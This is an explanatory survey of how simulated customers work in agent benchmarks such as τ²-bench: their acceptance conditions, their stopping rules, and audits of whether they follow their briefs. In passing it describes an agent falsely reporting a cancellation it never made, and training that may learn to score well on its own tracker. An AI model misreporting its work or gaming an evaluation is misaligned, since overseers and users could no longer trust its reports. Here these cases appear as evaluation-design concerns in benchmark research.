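John Smith's task is different because he can make both repairs on his phone himself, using one function for airplane mode and another for reseating the SIM. Any recent language model could suggest these steps for a phone with no service, and only the instruction to wait for the agent prevents him from taking them. If he ignored that instruction and fixed the phone himself, the agent would still pass, because the grader checks only whether the phone has service at the end.

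### The cost of guiding someone

To find out how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three ways.

In the default condition, the agent guides a simulated user who controls the phone. In the no-user condition, the agent has no conversation. It receives a ticket with the customer's name, number, complaint and criterion for success, and controls every tool, including those on the phone. Barres and colleagues reworded the manual to match, changing "ask the user to do X" to "perform X". In the oracle-plan condition, the agent works with the simulated user again but receives the full sequence of tool calls that solves the task, for both sides, so it only has to get the user to carry out their part.

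GPT-4.1 passed 34% of tasks when it had to guide a customer, 18 percentage points fewer than when it worked without one, which implies a success rate of about 52% without a customer. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the drop was 25 points. GPT-4.1 also played the customer. Since the same model could solve about half the tasks when it had the agent's tools and manual, the customer role greatly limited how much of that ability it used.

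Having the plan also raised success rates, more for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1. So these agents had trouble both working out what to do and getting someone else to do it. Barres and colleagues also tried a more detailed manual with a workflow for each kind of fault. It helped slightly in the default and no-user conditions but lowered scores when the agent already had the plan, perhaps because the two sets of directions together were confusing.

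The customer mattered less on longer repairs, which were hard even for an agent that could do everything itself. With a customer, both models scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Without one, they scored higher, but the gap shrank from 30 or 40 points to less than 20 as the number of actions grew.

Sierra presented the drop of up to 25 points as evidence that collaboration is hard for agents. That is broadly right, but besides removing the need to explain things, the no-user condition gives the agent a ticket with facts it would otherwise have to ask for and lets it see the phone's output unfiltered. In the no-user run of John Smith's task, the agent saw the invalid SIM in its first check of the phone. The condition also removes the customer's own mistakes, although in telecom these were too rare to explain much of the gap. The drops of 18 and 25 points are best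 read as the effect of working through this particular customer, who withholds whatever the agent doesn't ask for.

Barres and colleagues' results are also from 2025. In Inspect Evals, GPT-5 passed about 94% of the telecom tasks, with GPT-4.1 still playing the customer. Jain and Sandhu's GPT-5.5 agent scored between 83% and 97%, depending on the customer model. An agent that passes 95% of tasks with a customer can gain at most five percentage points by working without one, so the gap Barres and colleagues measured between the two conditions has mostly closed for the strongest agents.

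The gap may have closed only for customers as cooperative as this one. Xie and colleagues used an automated search to find ways for the customer to talk that made agents fail while leaving the task solvable. Telecom scores fell by 13 to 39.5 points across seven agents from 2026.

### Tools that the agent has to hand over

In the telecom domain, the customer has all of their tools from the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) adds a banking domain where many tools are "discoverable", meaning they appear only in the bank's internal documents. There are 51 of these, compared with 14 tools that the agent always has. Some discoverable tools are for the agent, and others are for customers to use themselves, as they would in a banking app.

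To let a customer use such a tool, the agent has to find it in the documents, call a special function with the tool's exact name, and tell the customer what the tool does and which details to enter. The agent's instructions warn that "Just explaining isn't enough", because the customer can't act without the function call. They also warn against handing over tools that nobody will use, because this disturbs the database logs. Handing out tools freely could presumably make the agent fail, since the grader compares databases.

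In telecom, only an instruction kept the simulated user from acting unasked, so John Smith could break the rules and reseat his SIM without being asked. In banking, the software enforces part of this restriction by preventing the customer from using a discoverable tool before the agent provides it. The agent also has more to do because it must work out from the documents whether it or the customer should perform a step.

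Shi and colleagues wanted to stop simulated users from being "unwitting oracles", customers who reveal where the conversation is going because it is in their prompt. Tools help because a customer can follow an instruction without knowing the result in advance.

But the banking briefs also contain many conditional rules, and some of these bring the problem back. Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because of the annual fee. The bank's rules allow the agent to waive the fee for a year because she has held the card for more than two. Her brief tells the simulator to accept the waiver if the agent offers it, but not to ask for it, because she doesn't know it exists. The simulator therefore has information that she lacks, whereas John Smith's simulator never received the corresponding fact about the SIM card. A mocked phone can't hide the waiver in the same way, because it can hide only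 facts that a tool can return, and the bank's offer has to come from the agent.

Conditional rules are more useful for events during the call. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the customer asks the agent to freeze three debit cards and, once it has done so, reveals that one was in a jacket pocket. The scenario's author decides exactly when the customer reveals this, and the simulator improvises the rest of the conversation.

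Banking customers may also make false claims, as Raj does. In one task, the customer claims the bank has approved all their disputed transactions and asks for the credits, although the agent has just seen that one dispute is still under review. The rule against inventing facts allows this because the claim comes from the brief. An agent that has learned from telecom to rely on what the customer reports would fail this task.

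### Customers who try things on their own

Runs are easier to repeat and interpret when simulated customers act only on request, one step at a time. The phone then changes only when the agent asks for a change or makes one from its side, so a reviewer can credit the agent for a repair or trace a failure back to the step that went wrong. A customer who experimented could fix the phone by luck in one run and disable mobile data in the next.

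Real customers don't wait like this. Many people with no signal would restart the phone before contacting anyone, and would keep trying things while the agent was typing. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found similar behavior in people who shared control of a web browser with an agent. They stepped in when it got stuck, did a few steps themselves and handed control back, and some took over before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo. They could watch the agent work, which a caller cannot, so they probably intervened more readily than a telecom customer would.

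Direct evidence is harder to find, because the people whom Zhou and colleagues recruited played only retail and airline customers, who have no tools.

Tool calls also remove much of what makes telephone support difficult. Sierra says that an agent must make sure the user knows how to find the right setting. In the benchmark, switching on roaming is a single function call, so the simulated customer never looks for a menu, opens the wrong one or has to describe an unfamiliar screen. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that τ²-bench does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice. A high telecom score shows that an agent can choose the right steps, order them sensibly and ask for them clearly enough, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent could talk a nervous caller through the settings.

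Giving simulated users more freedom can make the results a weaker measure of how good the agent is. *VISTA* lets its simulated users look things up and explore on their own initiative, and in an online shop their tools can include cancelling or returning an order. This is closer to how people shop, but a customer who can cancel the order has less need of the agent.

A compromise would be to script the customer's initiative, the way the banking briefs script the card in the jacket pocket. John Smith's brief could tell him to restart his phone unprompted after the first fix fails, or to claim he has reseated the SIM when he hasn't. Every agent would then face the same unrequested action at the same point, and the task would still have one correct final state. The agent would have to notice that the phone's state had changed, or that the customer's report could not be right.

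## When the simulated user accepts that the problem is solved

John Smith's phone needed two repairs. After the first, the conversation continued because his brief has him consider the issue resolved "when the status bar shows that you have signal". This requirement is an acceptance condition, an observable result that must occur before the simulated user treats its problem as solved. Without one, the language model would have to infer when John would be satisfied, and the answer might differ each time the task was run.

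### Two faults and one condition

John's condition for accepting that the problem was solved depended on the signal. Turning off airplane mode removed one fault, but he still had no signal, so he said so and asked what to try next. Only reseating the SIM card met the condition.

Suppose the agent had stopped after the first repair and told John that airplane mode had been the cause. A customer who followed the brief would have objected, giving the agent another chance. If the agent had nothing more to suggest, or if John had wrongly accepted its explanation, the episode would have ended with the SIM card still loose. It would have scored zero, because the grader checks only for service and gives no partial credit for fixing one of the two faults.

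Barres and colleagues built this strictness into the program that generates telecom tasks. Each fault comes with functions that create it, repair it and check the result. For every combination of faults, the program confirms that the task is solved once all the repairs are made, and not before.

John's brief also says he might need a second tool call to see the updated status, because some of the phone's functions don't return it. This is in some tension with the standing rule that he may use a tool only when the agent asks, but he couldn't tell whether his condition had been met without looking at his own screen.

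### Why the speed test has to return "excellent"

Unlike a phone signal, a data connection can be partly fixed. In the mobile-data task, the customer's connection keeps stopping or is very slow, and there is no wifi. The customer considers the issue resolved when a speed test returns "excellent".

According to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an independent guide to the benchmark's data and code, the final checks in such a task require mobile data to be on and the speed test to report excellent internet, so a lower rating fails. The brief that Barres and colleagues print doesn't mention the lower ratings. However, *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which the customer demands excellent speed in the first message, "not just 'okay' or 'good'", so the released briefs may be more explicit than the printed one.

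*SEAL* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows two runs of a version in which the customer is in France. The phone has two faults: data roaming is off and Data Saver mode is on. The agent in one run is a small Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and the agent in the other is the same model after training with the method the paper proposes.

| | Baseline agent | Agent trained with SEAL |
|---|---|---|
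| First repair | The customer turns on roaming | The customer turns on roaming |
| Speed test | 55 Mbps, "Good" | 55 Mbps, "Good" |
| The customer's reply | Good, but I want excellent | Good is not enough |
| The agent's next move | Suggests checking data usage, resetting network settings or escalating | Checks for data restrictions and finds Data Saver on |
| Ending | The customer asks for escalation and leaves | Data Saver goes off and the test returns 275 Mbps, "Excellent" |
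| Score | 0 | 1 |

If the condition had been "my internet works again", both customers could have stopped at 55 Mbps, since they had been abroad without a usable connection until then. The baseline agent, which never found the second fault, would have satisfied its customer as fully as the agent that went on to find it.

The grader would still have failed both. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), which reports a run with the same two faults, lists separate checks for working mobile data and for excellent speed. "My internet works again" covers only the mobile data check. A customer with that stopping condition would end the conversation before the agent had met the speed requirement, which it had not been told about.

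The weaker wording is also harder to apply. A speed test returns a word that the simulator can compare with the brief, but no function on the phone returns "works", so the simulator would have to judge that for itself.

A demanding customer can also prompt the agent to keep looking for problems. In Zhao and colleagues' successful run, the phone had four faults: it was restricted to 2G, airplane mode was on, mobile data was off, and Data Saver was on. After three repairs, the customer had a strong 5G signal and working data, and asked whether the Data Saver icon was a concern. The agent said no, but added that turning Data Saver off would be best for excellent speed. The agent might well have left the setting alone for a customer who only wanted to get online.

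The standing rule on paraphrasing can make a threshold like this unclear. In Zhao and colleagues' other run of the same task, the customer asked for "great internet speed". The phone's speed test doesn't use that word in any of the published results, and an agent could reasonably treat "Good" as close enough. The customer can correct the agent after seeing the result, but a simulator that had softened "excellent" to "great" might also lose track of which of the two it required. It would be safer to exempt the acceptance condition's wording from the paraphrasing rule.

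### What the customer refuses

A brief also needs to say which solutions the customer will refuse. The mobile-data customer, for example, will buy extra data but won't change plans. If the monthly allowance has run out, either extra data or a larger plan could get the phone working again, but this customer will accept only the extra data. Ivan Hernandez's insistence on a gift card refund can rule out every solution.

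Sophia Silva's brief has a conditional fallback: "If and only if the price is above $500, drop the second passenger". The "if" means that she flies alone when the price for two is $520, and the "only if" rules out dropping her companion for any other reason. Without "only if", the simulator might also drop him because the agent couldn't find an aisle and a middle seat together, and the database would then contain a booking that the answer key doesn't allow.

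Several such rules together can leave the customer with no acceptable booking. Sophia will use only one of her travel certificates and no other form of payment. Suppose two tickets cost $450 and her largest certificate was worth $400. She couldn't drop her companion, because the price was below $500, and she couldn't pay the difference with a card, so the correct outcome would be no booking. A simulator with some common sense would probably buy one ticket, and the agent would fail for helping. The task's author has to check the prices and certificates in the database to rule this out.

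Sophia also cannot look up the price herself. If the agent quotes $260 without saying that this is per person, she will agree to two tickets and pay $520. Her fallback works only if the agent tells her the total, whereas John can read his own status bar.

### The customer's acceptance and the grader's verdict

The simulated customer usually decides when the conversation ends, but its opinion doesn't count toward the score. Sierra presents this as a strength of the benchmark, because every completed task changes the simulated environment in a way that a program can check without relying on anyone's opinion. The customer's judgment of whether the problem is solved can therefore differ from the program's result.

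| | The grader passes the agent | The grader fails the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The customer accepts** | John Smith sees a signal and ends the conversation. | The customer stops when the speed is only "good", or believes an agent that falsely reports a cancellation. |
| **The customer does not accept** | The SIM card is locked, and the agent correctly transfers the customer to a human. | The customer in France rejects "good", and the agent runs out of ideas. |

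An agent can deserve to pass even if the customer leaves without a solution. *Banking Data And Task Explorer* counts 32 telecom tasks, out of 2,285, with a fault that the agent cannot repair, such as a SIM card locked with a PIN. The correct action in these tasks is to transfer the customer to human support. Similarly, Raj Sanchez should not get the cancellation he argues for. If scores depended on customer satisfaction, agents could raise them by breaking the policy whenever a customer pushed hard enough.

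When the customer accepts and the grader fails the agent, either the customer or the grader may be wrong. Retail and airline customers have no tools, so they can't check whether the agent has done what it says. If an agent says it has cancelled an order but never called the cancellation tool, the customer will thank it and the grader will correctly give it a zero.

A simulated customer who stops too early can make a competent agent fail. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) gives an example from τ-bench. The agent reads back the details of a flight from Dallas to Newark, with one checked bag and no insurance, and asks for confirmation. The customer tells it to go ahead and includes the stop marker in the same message. The agent has done everything right so far, but the conversation ends before it can book the flight. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports the same mistake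 in a retail task, where the customer approved the last change to an order and stopped.

The agent's policy makes this mistake more likely. In retail, for example, the agent must list the details of any change and wait for an explicit yes before making it. After saying yes, the customer has nothing left to ask for, so the language model playing the customer can easily treat the conversation as over before the agent acts.

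A premature stop is harder to catch than a misspelled marker, which a simple program can find. The reviewer has to know what the customer wanted and whether the agent had done it yet. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users, has a prompt for auditing the format of their output that explicitly excludes premature stops and classifies them as errors about the goal.

If a benchmark records whether the simulated customer was satisfied, a reviewer can go straight to the episodes in which the customer was satisfied but the agent failed. The simulated user in *EgoBench* (2026) sends one signal when its needs have been met and another, "Bad Service Agent", when it is dissatisfied. τ²-bench has markers for a transfer and for an incomplete brief, but none for a customer who gives up unhappy. When Zhou and colleagues ran the original τ-bench tasks, they measured satisfaction separately by asking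 the person or the simulator to judge the agent in a survey after each conversation.

A stop marker on a failed episode doesn't by itself show whether the simulated customer or the agent was at fault. Zhao and colleagues compared two trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench and τ³-bench. On 139 tasks, one version passed and the other failed. The customer ended 43 of those failed episodes normally, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many of these customers stopped too soon and how many believed a mistaken agent.

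The other 96 failures came from agents that made too many errors. In one of these runs, where the customer asked for "great" speed, the customer made all four repairs, but the agent kept trying to call phone functions that only the customer can call. Its fifth such attempt, a speed test, used up the permitted errors and ended the run. The run scored zero even though every setting was correct, because the customer never got to run the speed test.

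### Rewriting the rules for stopping

Kong, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the simulator rules for *InfoPO*, making them stricter about when the customer may stop. In the telecom version, the customer may send the stop marker only when the goal is "ACTUALLY COMPLETE". In the prompt's example, a customer who needs an "excellent" speed test result must not stop at "good". The customer must also check the phone before answering any question about its state.

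Simulated airline and retail customers follow a different rule. They must not end the conversation until they have stated all their requirements and the agent has completed every task, and they must not stop "just because the agent seems helpful". Kong and colleagues also allowed the transfer marker only when the brief calls for a transfer or the system cannot complete the task for technical reasons.

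They tested the new rules on an agent with 7 billion parameters.

| Simulated customer | Average τ²-bench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, standard rules | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, rewritten rules | 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1, standard rules | 21.5% |

Better instructions gave an improvement about 70% as large as switching to a stronger model did. Preventing early stops may not explain all of that improvement, because the rewritten telecom prompt also asks the customer to be helpful and to carry out requests promptly, which could raise an agent's score by itself. Kong and colleagues did not report results for GPT-4.1 with the rewritten instructions, so it is unclear how much a stronger model still benefits from them.

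One of the new rules requires airline and retail customers to wait until "execution results" confirm that the agent has finished. Customers can't do this because they never see the results of the agent's tool calls. In practice, they can only wait for the agent to say that it is done. This should still prevent the mistake in the Dallas booking, because the customer would have to stay for one more message, but it doesn't help when an agent reports a booking it never made.

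*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* describes a fix that doesn't rely on the simulator following its instructions. If the simulated customer ends the conversation at an invalid point, the software removes the end-of-conversation marker and lets the conversation continue. This still requires deciding which endings are invalid, and that decision can also be wrong.

Because changing the stopping rules changes the test, Kong and colleagues kept the official prompts for training and for their main comparisons with other methods. They used the new prompts only to see how sensitive the results were to the simulated customer.

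### Would a real customer hold out for "excellent"?

Many real customers would have accepted the 55 Mbps that the customer in France turned down. *Connecting the Unconnected* (2025), a field survey of internet users in emerging economies, found that 70% had speeds below 50 Mbps. These users weren't reporting a fault, and someone who pays for a fast connection can fairly expect a higher speed than theirs. Still, few travellers who had just gone from no data to 55 Mbps would stay on the line to ask for more.

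The demand looks odder given the personas in the telecom tasks, which Barres and colleagues assigned at random. One is a 64-year-old retired librarian who uses her phone mainly for calls, texts and photographs of her grandchildren. Technology makes her anxious, and she worries that rebooting the phone will delete her pictures. The persona affects how she talks but doesn't change the condition for accepting that the problem is solved, so she may insist on a speed she doesn't need.

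Sometimes the customer can't get the result they want. In a case from CCTS, the Canadian complaints body for telecoms, a provider measured a customer's download speed at 10.1 Mbps, went through troubleshooting and tried a new SIM card. The provider also told the customer that coverage in the area was poor, which no phone setting can fix.

People may also use a partial solution without accepting it. Consumer Protection's *slow internet and installation delays*, a New Zealand government guide, gives the example of Kerri, whose provider offers her free mobile data instead of repairing her home connection. Eight weeks after complaining, she is still using the mobile data, and she takes the dispute further. A simulated customer can't pursue a complaint later like this, because the episode ends when the customer stops the conversation.

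Complaints bodies also separate the customer's acceptance from their own verdict. CCTS's *Service Delivery* explains that a provider must be willing to offer a reasonable resolution even if the customer doesn't accept it. A fair offer short of a full repair can meet that standard, but the telecom grader cannot credit one.

Real customers would also have trouble measuring the result. The mocked phone gives consistent speeds, which *SEAL* and *Trajectory2Gym* both report as exactly 55 Mbps with Data Saver on and 275 with it off. *Measuring Internet Speed* (Feamster and Livingood, 2019) lists the age of the device, the capacity of the test server and other traffic on the connection among the things that can affect a real speed test. *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* (2025) found that the measured speed can also vary significantly during a test,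 which a single overall figure hides. A real customer might get "good" and then "excellent" a few minutes later without changing any settings.

The unrealistic customer is the better choice for finding out whether an agent can locate every fault. If customers settled at 55 Mbps in some runs and held out in others, the same agent would pass or fail by luck. But the fixed demand doesn't test whether the agent can work out how good a repair needs to be, which is part of the job. A benchmark could test this by giving some customers a lower threshold, such as enough speed for a video call, and setting the grader's check to match. The agent would then have to ask what the customer needed the connection for.

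## Measuring whether the simulated user follows its brief

An acceptance condition, like every other line of the brief, works only if the simulated user follows it. The grader can't check this because it measures only what the agent achieved. For τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had people read the conversations instead.

### An audit by hand

The audit covered 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. Two annotators reviewed each conversation alongside the standing rules, the brief and descriptions of any customer tools. They judged every customer turn on four criteria: whether it followed the standing rules, followed the brief, used tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally and consistently. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible for the agent to complete.

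| Domain | Conversations | All errors | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 (47%) | 13 (13%) |
| Retail | 50 | 20 (40%) | 6 (12%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 (16%) | 3 (6%) |

The original table's caption wrongly says that telecom had no critical errors. The table lists three, and the paper's introduction gives a rate of 6%.

Most of the errors were harmless. In 19 of the 47 airline errors and 11 of the 20 retail errors, the customer broke a rule about the form of the conversation, which an agent can usually get past. The critical errors came mainly from forgotten constraints and premature stops. In one airline task, the customer was supposed to ask for a human if the outbound flight was unavailable. When the agent reported that it was, the customer told it to look for other flights and wrote the stop marker in the same message, so the agent could neither search nor transfer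 the customer. The annotators classified this error as a forgotten constraint, although it was also a premature stop.

Critical errors by the simulated user limit the score an agent can reach. If they occur in 13% of airline conversations, even a perfect agent will fail about one in eight. If the errors are independent across runs, that agent will pass all four runs of a task only 57% of the time (0.87⁴). The GPT-4.1 agent failed 26% of retail tasks, so a 12% critical error rate could account for nearly half of its failures, though it would probably have failed some of those tasks anyway.

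The samples are small, and Barres and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed. The fall in total errors from 40% in retail to 16% in telecom is too large to be due to chance, but the fall in critical errors from six in 50 conversations to three in 50 could be due to chance.

### A checklist for every task

Reading conversations by hand is too slow to repeat for every new model that might play the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu used language models for most of the reading and scored the customer separately from the agent.

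For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria that the customer had to meet. It worked from the brief, the standing rules, the customer's tools and one sample conversation, used only to show what situations might come up. Each criterion had to quote the instruction it came from, concern only the customer, and be falsifiable from a transcript. A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer.

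The 2,141 criteria fall into four families:

| Family | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Inventing a fact or a phone reading, or claiming an action that never happened |
| Premature disclosure | Volunteering facts, getting ahead of the agent's diagnosis, or reciting the brief |
| Goal deviation | Stopping early, accepting a forbidden or insufficient outcome, or abandoning the goal |
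| Missed information | Withholding a fact the agent asked for, or skipping an action it requested |

The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of episodes in which the customer meets every criterion that applies. If *cᵢⱼ* is 1 when the customer passes criterion *j* in episode *i*, and 0 otherwise, then

*fᵢ* = *cᵢ*₁ × *cᵢ*₂ × … × *cᵢₘ*

UFS = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *fₙ*) / *n*

where *m* is the number of criteria that apply to the episode and *n* is the number of episodes. One failure makes the product zero, so the score is strict. There are 5.7 criteria per task on average, and a customer that passed each of them 97% of the time, independently, would score only about 84%.

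The results cover the seven customer models over the 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The averages weight the four domains equally.

| Customer model | Cost per conversation | Agent's success rate | UFS | UFS in telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | $0.056 | 79.6% | 86.4% | 71.1% |
| Gemma-31B | $0.018 | 73.7% | 84.5% | 78.1% |
| Sonnet-4-6 | $0.184 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 47.4% |
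| Gemma-26B | $0.015 | 72.0% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $0.006 | 72.0% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 77.9% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.014 | 64.4% | 59.9% | 32.5% |

The agent's average success rate varied by 15.2 percentage points. In the retail and airline domains the spread was close to 30 points, which is larger than the gap between many competing agents. More expensive models did not reliably follow their instructions better. Sonnet-4-6 cost about ten times as much as Gemma-31B but followed its instructions less often.

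Telecom customers were the least faithful here, though they had looked the most reliable in the manual audit. Averaged over the seven models, they met every criterion in 55% of episodes, compared with 78% to 82% in the other three domains. The most likely reason is that Jain and Sandhu counted premature disclosure, while all eight telecom errors that Barres and colleagues' annotators recorded were early transfers. A mocked phone can keep a customer from misreading the signal, but it doesn't prevent early disclosure, and it doesn't always stop the customer from making things up, as Gemma-26B did in its false report about airplane mode.

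### Why a successful episode can hide a breach

The customer had broken at least one criterion in 24.4% of the episodes that the agent passed. Some kinds of breach were much more likely than others to show up in the agent's score.

Goal deviation was fairly rare, with 134 failures, but damaging. Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's pass rates with and without each type of failure, for the same customer model in the same domain. The pass rate was 51.5 points lower on average when the customer deviated from its goal. Premature disclosure was the most common failure, with 480 cases, but the pass rate was only 4.3 points lower on average when it occurred. In the median comparison, the agent did slightly better when the customer disclosed information too early.

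These comparisons are observational, and a customer may lose track of its goal more often on tasks that are also hard for the agent. They include only combinations of model and domain with at least five episodes on each side, which excludes many combinations because goal deviation is rare. But a 50-point gap is hard to explain by task difficulty alone, and goal deviation can cause failure directly, since the database ends up in the wrong state if the customer accepts the wrong outcome.

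When a simulated customer leaks information, the correct final state doesn't change. In one call, Qwen3.6-35B, playing the customer, opened with John Smith's name and number. GPT-5.5 would almost certainly have asked who was calling, so the leak saved it a step without changing the result, and it still had to find the fault. Successful episodes with such leaks had an average of 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions, and both numbers fell for all seven customer models.

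A weaker agent might have failed at the step that the customer removed. In an online-shop example from *VISTA*, one simulated customer, asked for an order number, gave only the number. The agent concluded that the order didn't exist, when it should have asked a follow-up question to verify the account. Another simulated customer with the same task volunteered extra account details, and the agent completed the return. Those details hid a fault that real shoppers would have run into. The small effect of disclosure in UserProxyBench may therefore depend as much on GPT-5.5 as on disclosure itself.

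The agent's score is therefore a poor way to choose a customer model. In telecom, GPT-5.5 passed 94.7% of tasks with either Sonnet-4-6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, although Sonnet-4-6 followed its instructions in 47% of episodes and GPT-4.1-mini in 74%. Conversation length was a better guide, as the average number of agent turns correlated with UFS at 0.955 across the seven models. However, this correlation is based on only seven points, and part of it is built in, since a customer who says everything at once shortens the conversation.

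UFS combines criteria that have little to do with each other. A model's tendency to leak information barely predicts whether it will invent facts or lose its goal (the correlation is 0.071). Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B rises from sixth place to third and Gemma-26B drops from fourth to last. Qwen3.6-35B is therefore a poor choice for testing whether an agent asks the right questions, while Gemma-26B is the riskier of the two for testing repairs.

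The measurements have weaknesses, most of which Jain and Sandhu list. The same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, so it could have misread a rule the same way in both steps. Each customer model played each task only once, which makes the 50-task airline results especially noisy. The measurements cover only one agent. One author, who knew the grader's decisions, checked the method by reading ten tasks from start to finish and another 50 criteria or judgments.

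They also ran a check without a judge, using a program to compare the actions telecom customers took on their phones with the actions each repair requires. In 54 of 658 episodes an expected action was missing, and in 23 of those the judge had passed the customer on every criterion. Some of the missing actions may be the agent's fault, because a customer is not supposed to act until asked. Counting all 54 episodes as failures would lower the telecom scores by 1 to 7 points without changing the ranking.

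### Tracking the goal turn by turn

A checklist applied at the end shows that a simulated customer went wrong, but the customer can't use it to correct itself. In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed a record that a program updates after every turn. They first sorted the mistakes that two small models made when playing the customer. The most common was confusion (33%), such as asking to return two items when the brief said to return one and exchange the other, followed by contradicting the brief (23%) and ending the conversation at the wrong time (21%). In the rest, the customer ran out of turns (12%) or fixated on one part of the goal (11%).

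Their method, User Goal State Tracking, splits a brief into parts of five kinds and gives each part a status. Mei Davis's brief, with its water bottle and office chair, might divide like this:

| Kind of part | Example | Status at the start | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | She is in debt and sad | Aligned | Becomes misaligned at the first contradiction, for good |
| Policy | She keeps her messages very brief | Aligned | The same |
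| Task objective | Return the bottle | Incomplete | Becomes attempted, then complete |
| Requirement | Exchange the chair for the cheapest version | Incomplete | The same |
| Preference | If only one is possible, take the larger saving | Misaligned | Becomes aligned once she expresses it |

Mehri and colleagues count both "attempted" and "complete" as success, so the simulated customer is not penalized for the agent's actions. If Mei asks for the exchange and the agent rightly refuses, she has still followed her brief.

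They tested five open models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as customers on the original τ-bench tasks and on a harder version of MultiWOZ, an older set of booking dialogues. Averaged over the five kinds of part, the models failed between about 10% and 40% of the time, but the rate could differ sharply from one kind to another. On retail tasks, Llama-3.3-70B attempted or completed 99.6% of its objectives and expressed all of its preferences, but followed its policies, the rules for how it should behave, only 46.1% of the time.

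Some of that gap comes from the scoring. After a single long-winded message, Mei's brevity counts as misaligned for the rest of the conversation, while an objective needs only one adequate attempt. The judge was also least dependable on policies. Ten annotators tracked the goals in 30 conversations themselves and agreed with the judge on 85.7% of statuses overall but only 72.7% of policy statuses.

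Mehri and colleagues then used the record to improve the simulated customer in three stages. First, they showed the model its current goal state before each reply. This raised some averages by up to 5.4 points, but it lowered Gemma-3-27B's average on the MultiWOZ tasks from 83.0% to 73.9%. They then trained two small models on conversations produced with this help, and finally used reinforcement learning with the goal statuses as the reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 81.8% to 91.2% on airline tasks, slightly above the untrained 70-billion-parameter version. The gains on retail tasks were much smaller. Because goal tracking supplied both the reward and the final scores, some of the improvement may come from learning to score well on the tracker.

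*ARGUS* reports a less favourable result for goal tracking. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues scored simulated customers on faithfulness, policy, goal progress and format, and combined the four pass rates with a harmonic mean, so a low rate on any one of them sharply lowers the overall score. Prompted goal tracking scored lower than the plain τ²-bench customer in 14 of 18 comparisons, which covered six models and three sets of tasks. The researchers were promoting a rival method and devised the measure themselves, so this isn't a neutral test, but the result is consistent with the drop that Mehri and colleagues saw with Gemma. Goal tracking requires the model to rewrite a long text record after every turn, which gives it another chance to make mistakes.

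The rival method revives the agenda stack from Schatzmann and colleagues' simulator. At each turn the language model may only add a goal, remove one, modify one or wait, and a second step writes the message. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as the customer, the method raised the behavior score from 73.1% to 91.3% on retail tasks and from 75.1% to 87.0% on airline tasks. The agent's success rate rose by 14 points on retail tasks but fell by almost five on airline tasks. A more faithful customer can evidently help the agent by keeping track of all its goals, or make the agent's job harder by no longer giving things away.

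### Checking each message

In *VISTA*, an LLM judge checks each of the simulated customer's messages for consistency with the goal, the profile and the domain knowledge in the customer's prompt, and gives a separate percentage for each. Lu, Shea and colleagues tested customers for a shopping agent and an education agent, using two models and three kinds of customer, which called software functions, clicked through web pages, or did both. All the percentages were between 92% and 100%.

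The AppWorld-UL result looks far better than UserProxyBench's, mostly because errors are counted per message rather than per conversation. The 1.3% of replies that Chen and colleagues judged wrong would put at least one mistake in about 12% of ten-reply conversations. EgoBench, a benchmark built on first-person video, avoids this problem by failing a whole conversation if the simulated customer misses any of four criteria in any turn.

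The judge may also be lenient. In the education tests, it rated 99.7% of the web-page customer's messages as consistent with the goal. Two people who read a sample of these conversations rated the same quality at 2.16 out of 3 on average, where 2 means that the customer mostly follows the goal with minor lapses. They rated the function-calling customer higher, at 2.36, although the judge had rated it lower. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so their ratings give some reason to doubt the judge's near-perfect scores but are not a firm standard.

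Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether such measures could detect deliberate flaws in a simulated user. They took real sessions in which people and agents had built things like web apps and games, and replayed them once with a normal simulated user and once with a flawed one. They used ten kinds of flaw, and a set of measures passed if at least one measure in it reliably scored the flawed user lower.

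VISTA's measures, adapted to this setting, caught five of the ten. They detected when the user revealed its requirements too early or pursued a different goal, but not when it had lost its constraints, swapped its persona or favored one agent over another. Users told to approve broken work scored higher than normal users. One likely reason is that a consistency check tests for contradictions. A user that never mentions a constraint says nothing that conflicts with it, and one that approves everything has little chance to contradict itself. Failing to detect forgotten constraints is a serious weakness because they also caused most of the critical airline errors in τ²-bench.

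Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten flaws. But they designed these measures after seeing where the others failed, and some of the detections were weak. When the simulated user stopped too early, the measure that detected it rated the normal conversation better only 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

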